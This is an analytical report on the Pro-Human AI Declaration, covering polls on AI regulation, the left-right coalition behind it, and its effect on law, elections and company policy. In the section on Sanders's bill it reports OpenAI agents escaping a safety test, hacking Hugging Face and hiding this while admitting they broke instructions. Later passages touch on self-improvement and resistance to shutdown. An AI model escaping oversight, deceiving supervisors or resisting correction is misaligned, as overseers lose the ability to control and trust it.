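The best comparison is a Fox News poll from May 2026, described in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). The pollsters drew 1,002 people at random from a national file of registered voters, and interviewers spoke to most of them by phone. Asked what AI regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation. The poll used a better sample and a shorter question than FLI's and still matched its 80%, but FLI's 10% for the other side looks too low. Republicans chose protection almost as often as Democrats (77% versus 83%).

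An earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, included the argument that FLI left out, that AI should be developed fast to stay ahead of China. About eight in ten voters still preferred developing it carefully.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found even more support than FLI did. In it, 86% of adults said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. When FLI asked about a similar principle without mentioning any drawback, 72% agreed and 16% were not sure. Opinion may have moved between the two polls, since warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news before Quinnipiac's.

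In a March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), only 3% of respondents would rely on an AI tool alone to read medical scans, even if it had proved more accurate than a person, while 81% wanted both the tool and a person. Voters seem to mean it when they say people should stay involved, at least when a second opinion has no downside for them.

These majorities predate the declaration. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) reported a 2025 poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress. *To AI or Not To AI?* (RealClearPolling) cited a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21% said it had gone too far. More recently, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center) reported that 65%, including majorities of both parties, told University of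 Pennsylvania researchers that the government had done too little.

Answers to questions about AI in general depend heavily on the options a poll offers, and many Americans who seem hostile to AI in one poll would seem undecided in another. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. That was lower than Quinnipiac's figure because Gallup also let people answer that the harm and good were equal, and 52% did.

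Voters agree much less about who should make the rules. In the May poll, 54% said the technology industry has a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. They also split almost evenly on whether the United States should coordinate its rules with other countries. The declaration rejects industry self-regulation, and on that point its signers are further from public opinion than the 80% suggests.

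### A ban or safety standards?

Support for banning superintelligence depends on the alternative. The clearest evidence is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and also used volunteer web panels, but it compared several policies with one another:

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
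| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a temporary ban | 66% to 21% |

The ban would have covered any system more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. Most voters preferred it to doing nothing, but only about one in five preferred it to safety standards. Quinnipiac's results were similar. Given four options on the pace of development, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

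This is consistent with FLI's 69%, because superintelligence is a much narrower category than all AI more powerful than today's models. A voter can want both safety standards for the next chatbot and a ban on superintelligence. In the same June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it.

Other polls this autumn found majorities of different sizes against superintelligence. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that just over half of voters opposed companies building it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a poll on the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It is safe to conclude that most voters would accept a ban if someone proposed one,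 but it is much less clear that they would choose it over strict regulation.

### Polls from the other side

None of the declaration's best-known opponents appears to have published a poll. The nearest thing is a spring 2025 survey of 1,067 likely voters, which Rasmussen Reports conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and which found that 72% were concerned about AI. This is useful support for the other polls because Heartland has no obvious interest in exaggerating demand for regulation, although voters can be concerned about AI without wanting a law.

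A company or campaign group can also commission a poll and keep an unfavorable result private, so the lack of published polls from opponents is weak evidence that they expect to lose.

### Agreement and importance

A voter may want strict rules for AI companies and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes an extreme case. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and only 2% did both.

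The ranking was much the same before the midterm elections in November. AP-NORC found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

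AI ranks low among voters' concerns, but it has been rising. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, ranked it 29th of 39 issues, according to Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine*. Over the previous year, though, AI had gained more importance than any other issue and had overtaken abortion, guns and climate change. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected it to matter more in politics in the future, though people are not very good at predicting what they will care about.

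Even 6% of voters could decide a close race. In a district with 100,000 voters, 6,000 would put AI among their top two issues. If a tenth of them switched candidates over AI, the margin would move by 1,200 votes, or 1.2 points. But none of these polls measured whether anyone would switch. A better test would show people pairs of invented candidates whose positions on AI, taxes and abortion varied at random, and measure how much the position on AI changed their choices.

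Voters broadly support these rules but don't consider them very important, so legislators risk little by voting for a law on testing chatbots, or by letting it die in committee under pressure from lobbyists. Voters may care more about data centres, which the declaration omits, because they can see them and worry about their electricity bills. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

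## Has the left-right coalition held together?

The best-known organisations that signed in March were still listed on the declaration's website in December, though left and right have had mixed success working together. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at an event that FLI organised in September. But Humans First, a signer that had put Trump supporters and progressives on the same staff, abandoned that arrangement within about two months. Left and right have also found it easier to oppose bills together than to promote them.

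### How many have signed

More than 40 organisations backed the declaration at its launch, according to NBC News' *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. On 5 December 2026, the declaration's website listed 313 organisations and 908 people.

Nearly all the growth in the number of signatory organisations came in the first few weeks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) already listed about 310 on 19 April, and the totals on the website were the same on 17 July and in December. Either almost nobody signed in between or FLI stopped adding names.

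The April list also includes at least 14 organisations twice, among them the French AI safety centre CeSIA and a Brazilian federal university. Many others are tiny. Acid Ranger LLC, which a musician gives as his employer, has two entries, compared with one for the American Federation of Teachers, which has about 1.8 million members. An artist named José González signed as an individual and is also listed as an organisation. The number of organisations is therefore a poor guide to how many people the coalition represents.

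The website displays the logos of 42 organisations, three of which were not on the April list: Ekō, the feminist campaign group UltraViolet, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against hatred and false claims online. All three have more allies on the left than on the right, so the coalition's right wing, already small in New Orleans, has not visibly grown.

### One organisation for both sides

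Most signers only had to agree to a text. Humans First tried the harder task of recruiting conservatives and progressives into a single grassroots group, with a separate organiser for each side.

Amy Kremer ran its work with conservatives. She had co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally near the White House that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, ran its work with the left. The staff also included Joe Allen, formerly of Bannon's *War Room*, and Jeremy Ornstein, a former organiser in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump.

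In March the group held a public meeting at St. Michael's Church in Manhattan. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* puts the audience at close to 75, from Trump supporters to environmentalists. The organisers called on politicians to refuse money from "Big AI", by which they meant 11 companies and people who had invested more than $150 million in them. McCoy said he had talked to people he disagreed with politically, and suggested that they "fight it out on other issues".

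The room was less politically mixed than this suggests. A reporter for Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, thought the audience leaned liberal. All three organisers who spoke came from the left, while Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak from the stage. Earlier that month, Kremer and a local Republican official had been the most prominent figures at Humans First meetings in four Florida cities. The group was already sending speakers to places that shared their politics, whether conservative or progressive.

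Half an hour into the New York meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called Humans First "a censorship power play" in a post that received more than 21 million views. He was sharing an essay by Jordan Schachtel, publisher of The Dossier. Schachtel claimed that people close to effective altruism had created the group as a Trojan horse to make AI safety acceptable to conservatives and had recruited Allen to give it credibility. Elon Musk shared the post and called the essay "troubling".

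Allen replied that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged" and had worked on the subject for years. He thought it strange that Schachtel could not believe progressives and conservatives might agree about AI.

### Why Humans First became conservative

Exactly a month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as its leader. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported her explanation that the idea had been great in theory but "it just wasn't going to work". She said the left and the right use different words and organise in completely different ways.

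The *Examiner* does not quote McCoy or Ornstein on the change, and it is unclear whether they left by choice, lost their jobs or moved to another project. Both were still listed as individual signers of the declaration on 19 April, McCoy as a member of Humans First's staff and Ornstein under the Center for AI Safety. But the list is weak evidence of their later work, because it does not show when a signer last updated an entry.

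Critics said the group had made its conservative turn because Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, and an AI safety movement with mostly progressive donors needed conservatives to speak for it. The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, claimed that effective altruists were hiring Republicans "to provide them cover".

The critics were right that Humans First began inside the AI safety movement. Ornstein told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and given it a loan, which it would repay from donations. According to the *Examiner*, early money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer replied, "We have not taken any money from him." She said that Moskovitz had not donated to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First had separated from the center before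 she joined.

These accounts can all be true, since Moskovitz's money could have supported the centre years before the centre made its loan. The source of the money helps explain why someone wanted a conservative group to exist, but it is much weaker evidence about Kremer's own motives, and her history makes her an unlikely front for progressives. She says she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and many of the declaration's signers would give the same reason.

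Her explanation for the split is plausible too. The New York meeting already showed two political styles that rarely met. But Sacks's attack must have made a mixed group harder to sell to Trump's supporters, and both explanations could be true.

Humans First had given up its progressive wing, apparently to win conservatives' trust, but the suspicion continued. By August conservative outlets were disavowing the group, and critics still accused it of being a front aligned with the left, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Liberals carrying anti-Trump signs had joined its protests against data centres in July. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, said Trump's movement had always grown by converting people. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House.

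This suggests that the alliance works better between separate organisations than inside one. It does not show that the whole coalition has failed, because the signers had promised only to support a statement, and a union and a church can do that without working in the same organisation.

### What Humans First asked for next

On 18 May Humans First published a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI had also signed the declaration. As quoted in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), they asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. They meant systems that could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They compared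 the care these systems need to that taken with nuclear systems and aircraft.

This is close to the declaration's Independent Oversight principle, but the letter specifies that the government should give the approval, which the declaration leaves open. The letter also places the approval before release, whereas the declaration calls for a review before a company builds a highly autonomous system. The letter's approval step would therefore come too late to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control during training. Trump's allies asked for less than the declaration does on the danger that most worries Bengio and Russell.

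They still asked for more than the White House wanted. Axios reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval. When Trump later signed a scaled-back oversight order, Kremer claimed it as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*.

In October, Humans First published a broader "America First AI Policy" that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The declaration contains neither. Export controls have supporters in both parties, but visa restrictions would probably divide the signers, because several unions and progressive groups campaign for easier immigration. As Humans First adds policies to its programme, the rest of the coalition is likely to share less of it.

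### The Pro-Human Assembly

FLI brought the two sides together again at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington on 15 September. The speakers wanted to persuade Congress to move faster on AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Democrats, Republicans, labour leaders and Hollywood actors were also due to take part, according to Combs's *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* (2026).

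CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) reports that some heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the time, while Trump wanted to speed up. Bannon was therefore appearing beside Sanders, one of Trump's fiercest opponents, to argue against the policy of a president he supports. This was politically riskier than signing a statement, and it is the best evidence that his interest in the coalition has lasted.

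The D.C. summit does not appear to have produced a joint bill or a new statement that went beyond the declaration. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) described AI as scrambling political alliances and putting new pressure on Washington to act, and the Future of Life Institute called the event a "historic gathering" in its October newsletter. Sanders had his own bill to pause advanced AI, but Bannon's appearance at the same event did not commit him to supporting it.

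### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

On the same day, more than 50 organisations announced a separate Pro-Human AI Coalition. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes them as working in technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. The coalition's name makes it easy to confuse with the group that wrote the declaration, and the two do overlap. Aguirre co-founded the coalition with others including Tomicah Tillemann, who signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute and now runs the coalition. Frank McCourt, the billionaire founder of Project Liberty, is also a co-founder.

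The members are mostly a different kind of organisation. They include the think tanks Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital, an AI governance group at Oxford University, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules. The steering committee includes the Omidyar Network, which didn't sign the declaration as an organisation, and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

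Through five programmes, the Pro-Human AI Coalition coordinates AI policy, designs AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", works with countries other than the United States and China, develops campaign messages, and tries to create demand for better products. Its description of these aims mentions neither superintelligence nor the family, the subjects that brought many researchers and religious groups to the declaration. It puts more weight on who owns people's data, which has long been McCourt's cause.

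This may make the new coalition more effective, because policy staff and funders can work on such projects for years without settling what Bannon and Weingarten disagree about. But it also means the coalition's growth is weak evidence that the left-right alliance is growing, since a think tank and a foundation that already attend the same conferences can easily work together.

### Ekō's petition

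Ekō, a campaign group that mobilises consumers against large corporations, is collecting signatures from the public. Its goal is a million, but its petition pages do not show how many people have signed.

Ekō has published several versions of the petition, which differ greatly in tone. The version also called *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* accuses "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of treating the world as a laboratory. *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) has almost the same text. *Pro Human Declaration* goes further and says tech billionaires are "infiltrating the highest levels of government" to keep AI unregulated. But *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) blames no one and just lists the declaration's five themes. The sharing link on that page carries the label "human_dignity", so Ekō may be trying different messages on different audiences.

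This could matter for the count, because someone who signs after reading about filthy-rich billionaires has agreed to something rather different from someone who signs beneath five neutral headings. Both would presumably count towards the same million. The pages link to the 33 principles, but neither person has necessarily read them.

### Who each group blames

FLI's preamble attacks unaccountable institutions and an "influential fringe" without naming anyone. The groups that now use similar language are more specific:

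| Group | Whom it blames | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Ekō | Billionaires such as Musk and Altman | Racing to dominate AI, and a technology industry that spread disinformation and hate |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | "A handful of corporations" | Deciding how AI works and who owns people's data |
| Humans First | "Big Tech billionaires" | Removing Trump from social media and silencing people who questioned official accounts of Covid |

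Ekō and Humans First can both campaign against the same billionaires, but their complaints about technology companies are close to opposites. Ekō thinks the companies let too much false and hateful material spread, while Kremer complained in the press release announcing Humans First's new direction that they had removed too much. The two groups would disagree if a legislator asked whether companies should remove a post that one group considered disinformation and the other considered dissent.

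Naming Musk is less of a problem for the alliance than his past as a prominent Trump ally might suggest, because Bannon has attacked him for years. It is more awkward for FLI, because Musk paid for its first research grants and signed its 2023 letter. Ekō's hostility to billionaires also fits oddly with Richard Branson's signature and with McCourt's role in leading the coalition with a similar name.

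### The same statement or the same bill?

The clearest case of left and right backing one bill came while Humans First still included both. It supported the Florida AI Bill of Rights, a proposal by the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, that would have required a parent's permission for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. The state senate passed the bill, but the speaker of the Florida House refused to hold a vote. Kremer led a group to his office to demand one.

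In New York the organisers mentioned their support for the bill only briefly, in answer to a question. Nearly everyone at the meeting had raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance, and Spitfire News pointed out that a law like Florida's would probably require companies to check users' identities. A progressive who wanted to protect children from chatbots could easily sign the declaration's Child Protection principle and then oppose this bill. This disagreement existed from the start, but the principle was too general to reveal it.

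Spitfire News compared Humans First with Mothers Against Media Addiction, another cross-party group, which supported the Kids Online Safety Act, a bipartisan federal bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, its Republican sponsor, had implied that it was partly meant to limit what children could read online about being transgender, which alarmed many on the left. The Senate still passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, although the House didn't vote on it that year. Left and right can therefore vote for the same bill for different reasons, but the side that loses the next election must then leave enforcement to its opponents.

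The left and right have agreed more easily when the aim was to stop something. In late 2025, opponents of a federal block on state AI laws ranged from Bannon to the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, expected more such "horseshoe" coalitions between critics of big technology companies, social conservatives and America First populists. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano, who later signed the declaration, blamed Sacks's influence for the unpopularity of Trump's policy.

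Congress left the block on state AI laws out of that year's defence bill. Bannon and Warren did not have to agree on what the states should do, because without the block Florida can write one kind of law and California another. A federal law on testing or liability would take that choice away from at least one of the states.

Surveillance may be a more promising subject for a joint bill. Progressives and libertarians have worked together on it before, and Axios reported in August that Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking for libertarian support to stop data brokers from exploiting gaps in the law. In Pennsylvania and West Virginia, Republicans were joining Democrats on bills against the misuse of personal data. But other conservatives signed the declaration in larger numbers than libertarians did, and its principles don't mention government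 surveillance.

In spring 2026 signers on each side lobbied separately. The labour groups wrote to Congress about protecting workers, and Trump's allies wrote to the president about testing models. The two demands do not conflict, so one bill could contain both. For that to happen, the unions would have to bargain with Kremer, and her group would have to accept rules on employers that many Republicans oppose.

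## Has the declaration changed law, elections or company policy?

By December 2026, no public evidence clearly connected the declaration to a new law, an election result or a change in how a company builds AI. FLI did win one notable industry signature, from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Several proposals resemble parts of the text, but politicians and executives had many other reasons to worry about AI in 2026, so the resemblance doesn't show that the declaration influenced them.

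### What counts as an effect

A measure counts as an effect of the declaration only if something links the two, such as a lawmaker citing the text, a bill repeating its wording, or a signer drafting the measure. The declaration cannot have caused a policy announced in 2025, because the coalition ratified the text in January 2026 and FLI published it on 4 March.

FLI's Asilomar principles clearly influenced California's legislature, which endorsed them by name in a non-binding resolution in 2018. That endorsement came more than a year after the Asilomar conference, so nine months is early to judge the declaration's influence.

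In the table, "shown" means there is a direct link. "Plausible" means the dates fit and there was some contact or a close match in content, but no direct link. "Unsupported" covers everything else. An unsupported effect could still be real, since a senator's aide, for example, may have read the declaration and told nobody.

| Case | Closest thing to a link | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's partnership with FLI, March | FLI is a partner, but the work matches no principle | Unsupported |
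| Illinois's AI safety bill, spring | None known | Unsupported |
| President Trump's AI order, by July | Some signers lobbied for stricter rules | Unsupported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Bernie Sanders promoted it at FLI's event | Plausible |
| Heads of state's call for control of AI, September | FLI responded to it afterwards | Unsupported |
| Greg Casar's plan on self-improving AI, November | It overlaps with one principle | Plausible |
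| Midterm results, November | FLI claimed a victory | Unsupported |
| Suleyman's signature | His name is on the declaration's website | Shown |
| Microsoft's draft code, September | Suleyman unveiled it | Plausible |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety proposals, September | None known | Unsupported |

FLI, which has more than 35 staff, would have lobbied, advertised and made grants without the declaration, so its own influence is separate from the declaration's.

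### Florida and Illinois

On 9 March, five days after the launch, FLI announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed Florida's agencies to work with it. A notice linked from Hardin's launch release describes a course for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI, both aimed at dangerous companion apps. FLI plainly influenced Florida here, but the two sides had probably been talking before FLI published the declaration. None of the 33 principles mentions counsellors or reporting forms, and a state government rarely reads a document and negotiates a partnership within five days.

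The declaration could not have prompted the Florida AI Bill of Rights, which stalled in the state House, because DeSantis proposed the bill in December 2025, before the New Orleans meeting. Humans First campaigned for the bill but did not originate it.

Two later state actions seem closer to what the declaration calls for. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter archive lists Florida's "first criminal probe of an AI company" in its 1 May issue and Illinois's passage of "America's strongest AI safety bill" in its 1 June issue. The signers want criminal penalties for executives, but prosecutors can only apply existing offences. Illinois legislators could draw on California's and New York's frontier AI laws, which are far more detailed than the declaration. A speech by a bill sponsor citing the declaration's principles would change the assessment of its influence, but nobody appears to have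 pointed to one.

### Trump's executive order

FLI's May newsletter also reported that Trump had endorsed an AI "kill switch", which sounds like the declaration's Off-Switch principle. Anthropic's powerful new model, Mythos, is a likelier cause of that endorsement than the declaration. Mythos was the lead item in the same issue, and FLI said it had rattled Washington, Wall Street and Westminster. The idea of an off-switch is also much older than the declaration.

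In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI. That same month, Humans First published a letter from his allies on vetting dangerous models. By 1 July, Trump had signed a scaled-back order.

Some signers lobbied President Trump on a subject the declaration covers, and he then acted on it. Their lobbying may have had some effect, though they did not get what they asked for. It is much harder to tell whether the declaration itself contributed. The signers of the letter already had access to Trump's supporters, and they argued about biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure rather than the declaration's five themes.

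### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 3 September, calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he defined as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill later that month as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but it has not become law.

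The bill and the declaration share a target but differ in several ways:

| | The declaration | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| How long the ban lasts | Until scientists agree on safety and the public supports development | Permanently |
| Less advanced systems | Limits on self-improvement, self-replication and resistance to shutdown | A pause on advanced AI, and a ban on systems with listed "precursor" traits |
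| Other countries | Not mentioned | The US government works with them to prevent superintelligence |
| Enforcement | No agency named | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The details of the precursor traits and the department come from the libertarian magazine Reason, which objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The objection is serious if the traits describe abilities that ordinary coding assistants already have. A permanent ban also removes the declaration's best answer to people who hope superintelligence will cure diseases, which is that scientists and voters could one day lift the prohibition.

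Sanders was not on the declaration's list of signers in May, although The Philadelphia Inquirer included him among the public figures who had recently endorsed it. The newspaper was describing a remark by FLI's Ben Cumming, who said only that Sanders was fighting for the same thing as Bannon, Nader and Beck. If Sanders had signed, the case that the declaration had an effect would be much stronger, because he co-wrote the bill.

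The best evidence of a connection between the declaration and Sanders's bill is the Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September, which drew more than 650 people and which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes as "building on" the declaration. Sanders told the audience that he would introduce the bill the following week, according to Curi. FLI gave the bill publicity, but the event cannot have inspired it, because Sanders had announced the bill 12 days earlier.

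Sanders had more immediate reasons to act, and he could have written the same bill if the coalition had never met. In his announcement he cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios, over a thousand OpenAI agents had broken out of a safety test and hacked the company, looking for a way to complete their assignment. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it broke their supervisors' instructions. On the day of Sanders's announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as AGI.

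The assembly also showed why the declaration may be hard to turn into federal law. Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party, starting with chips. The two policies could coexist, since the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while signing arms treaties with it. But Sanders and Bannon would have to agree on what to offer China and what to withhold, and the declaration's principles offer no guidance on that.

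#### Casar's narrower plan

In November, Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a ban would be closer to the declaration than the original bill is, because the declaration's "No Reckless Architectures" provision rules out systems designed to improve themselves autonomously and sets no conditions for lifting that prohibition.

Casar might have taken the idea from the declaration, but there were many other possible sources. FLI, AI Safety Connect and Anthropic's chief executive had all warned about the pace of self-improvement in September, and METR and Anthropic published striking evidence about it in early November. The wording of a bill would help show where he got the idea. If Casar used the phrase "autonomously self-improve", he probably took it from the declaration, and he would face the same problem of defining it.

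He and Sanders still have the larger aim. According to Newsweek, Sanders told the Senate in early December that AI was a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban.

### The heads of state

World leaders at the United Nations called in September for limits on the race to superintelligence, and heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The title is similar to the declaration's first theme, Keeping Humans in Charge, but "control" is a common word in discussions of AI, so the similarity is weak evidence that the declaration influenced the statement.

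FLI responded to the leaders as an outside critic. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but said the urgency required practical solutions. If the leaders had used FLI's text, FLI would have had good reason to claim credit, and it would be odd to claim credit while complaining that the leaders were impractical.

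FLI's work on autonomous weapons that month is a better example of its diplomatic influence. It co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders (a group of former leaders). Ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations to begin in November on a binding treaty. None of this could have come from the declaration, which has no principle on autonomous weapons.

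### Protect What's Human

FLI's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, began on 9 February, almost a month before the declaration's launch. FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on it in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which were all due to elect a senator in November.

As a charity, FLI may not support or oppose candidates, so it had to campaign on the issue and hope that politicians noticed. Its $8 million budget was small for that purpose. About 30 million people live in the five states, so it had roughly 27 cents to spend per person, while a single competitive Senate race can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

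Even well-funded political advertising usually changes few votes. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements from the 2016 presidential election in 59 experiments. On average, seeing one moved people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point. Advertisements about an unfamiliar issue may change opinions more than advertisements about famous candidates, but FLI would need to compare opinion in similar states with and without the campaign to show this.

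Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, more than 15 times FLI's maximum budget for the advertisements. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. In his speech at the assembly, Sanders challenged AI executives to stop funding attacks on candidates who wanted "serious guardrails".

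### Is the pro-human movement winning?

Two days after the midterms, Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, claimed victory in *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). He said voters in both Republican and Democratic states had "embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI" and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money and failed to show they were pro-human.

Kleinman named no race, candidate or vote share, so nobody can check his claim from his statement. A list of winners who favoured regulation would not be enough either. Suppose 28 of the 35 senators elected in November supported stricter AI rules. If the same share of losing candidates supported them too, the issue would have made no difference. This is realistic because most voters in both parties want such rules and candidates have little reason to oppose them openly.

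A fair test would begin with a list of candidates who had campaigned on AI, drawn up before the election. Analysts would estimate how well each candidate should have done, given the state's usual vote and the national mood, and then calculate:

average lead over expectations of candidates who campaigned on AI − the same average for candidates of their party who did not

A study of Senate races alone could detect only a large effect. If 10 candidates in a party campaigned on AI and 25 did not, and results typically differed from expectations by 5 points, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points (1.96 × 5 × √(1/10 + 1/25)). Campaigning on AI could therefore help each of the 10 by 2 points and the effect could go undetected. Including House and state races would give a larger sample.

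Kleinman's contrast between pro-human candidates and those with Silicon Valley's money also doesn't always hold, because a candidate can be both. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The defeat of a candidate with industry support does not prove that voters were thinking about AI. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent heavily on advertisements that mostly did not mention cryptocurrency. If AI companies do the same, many voters will never learn which candidate the industry preferred. Most voters also put the economy or the state of democracy first on election day, so AI is unlikely to have decided many races.

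Kleinman may be right that regulating AI has become a safe or even helpful position. But he attributed the voters' anger partly to data centres placed "upon unwilling communities", a subject the declaration omits. If data centres decided some races, those results would be good news for FLI's wider movement, but we would learn almost nothing from them about the 33 principles.

The declaration's signers include at least one candidate, Joseph Thornton, who was running for District 10 of the Florida House of Representatives. His signature shows what he thought, but showing that it affected the election would require evidence that voters knew about it and cared.

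### Why Suleyman might have signed

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s website now has Suleyman among the four names at the top of its list of signers. FLI had not invited any of the large AI developers to New Orleans, and Hardin's launch release did not name him, so he probably signed after the launch. Neither he nor FLI appears to have said publicly when or why he signed.

Suleyman's public remarks suggest some reasons why he signed. When he launched Microsoft's superintelligence team in November 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as rejecting "narratives about a race to AGI". In an interview that Windows Central reported, he said superintelligence "should not be about replacing or threatening our species" and thought it crazy that anyone had to say so. These remarks are very close to FLI's complaint about a race to replace. Suleyman and FLI differ over whether a company can pursue superintelligence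 safely now, but signing only the "spirit" of the principles let him set that disagreement aside.

He also shares the coalition's dislike of AI that seems to be a person. In September he criticised Anthropic for training Claude to view itself as a conscious entity, and warned that this could lead to alignment failures (Daws, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO criticises Anthropic over model 'rights'*). A model that believes it has interests might have a reason to resist correction. He therefore agrees with half of the No AI Personhood principle, that developers should not build systems that would deserve personhood.

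Suleyman is less firm in opposing legal personhood. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that in November he said he would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious. The declaration rules out legal personhood regardless of such evidence. He could support protection from cruelty without contradicting the declaration, but supporting a right to own property or to sue would be much harder to reconcile with having signed it.

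### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September, the day before FLI's assembly, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Daws (2026), in *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, describes it as a consultation on limits for training and deployment. The education technology magazine THE Journal reported its main rules, which overlap with the declaration on some points:

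| Subject | The declaration | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People keep control and decide what to delegate | Human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing a task |
| Shutdown | Operators can shut powerful systems down quickly | Models must accept shutdown |
| Rules that obstruct a task | No specific principle | A model must fail the task rather than work around the rules |
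| Who sets the limits | Independent overseers with power to prohibit systems | Microsoft, after inviting comments |

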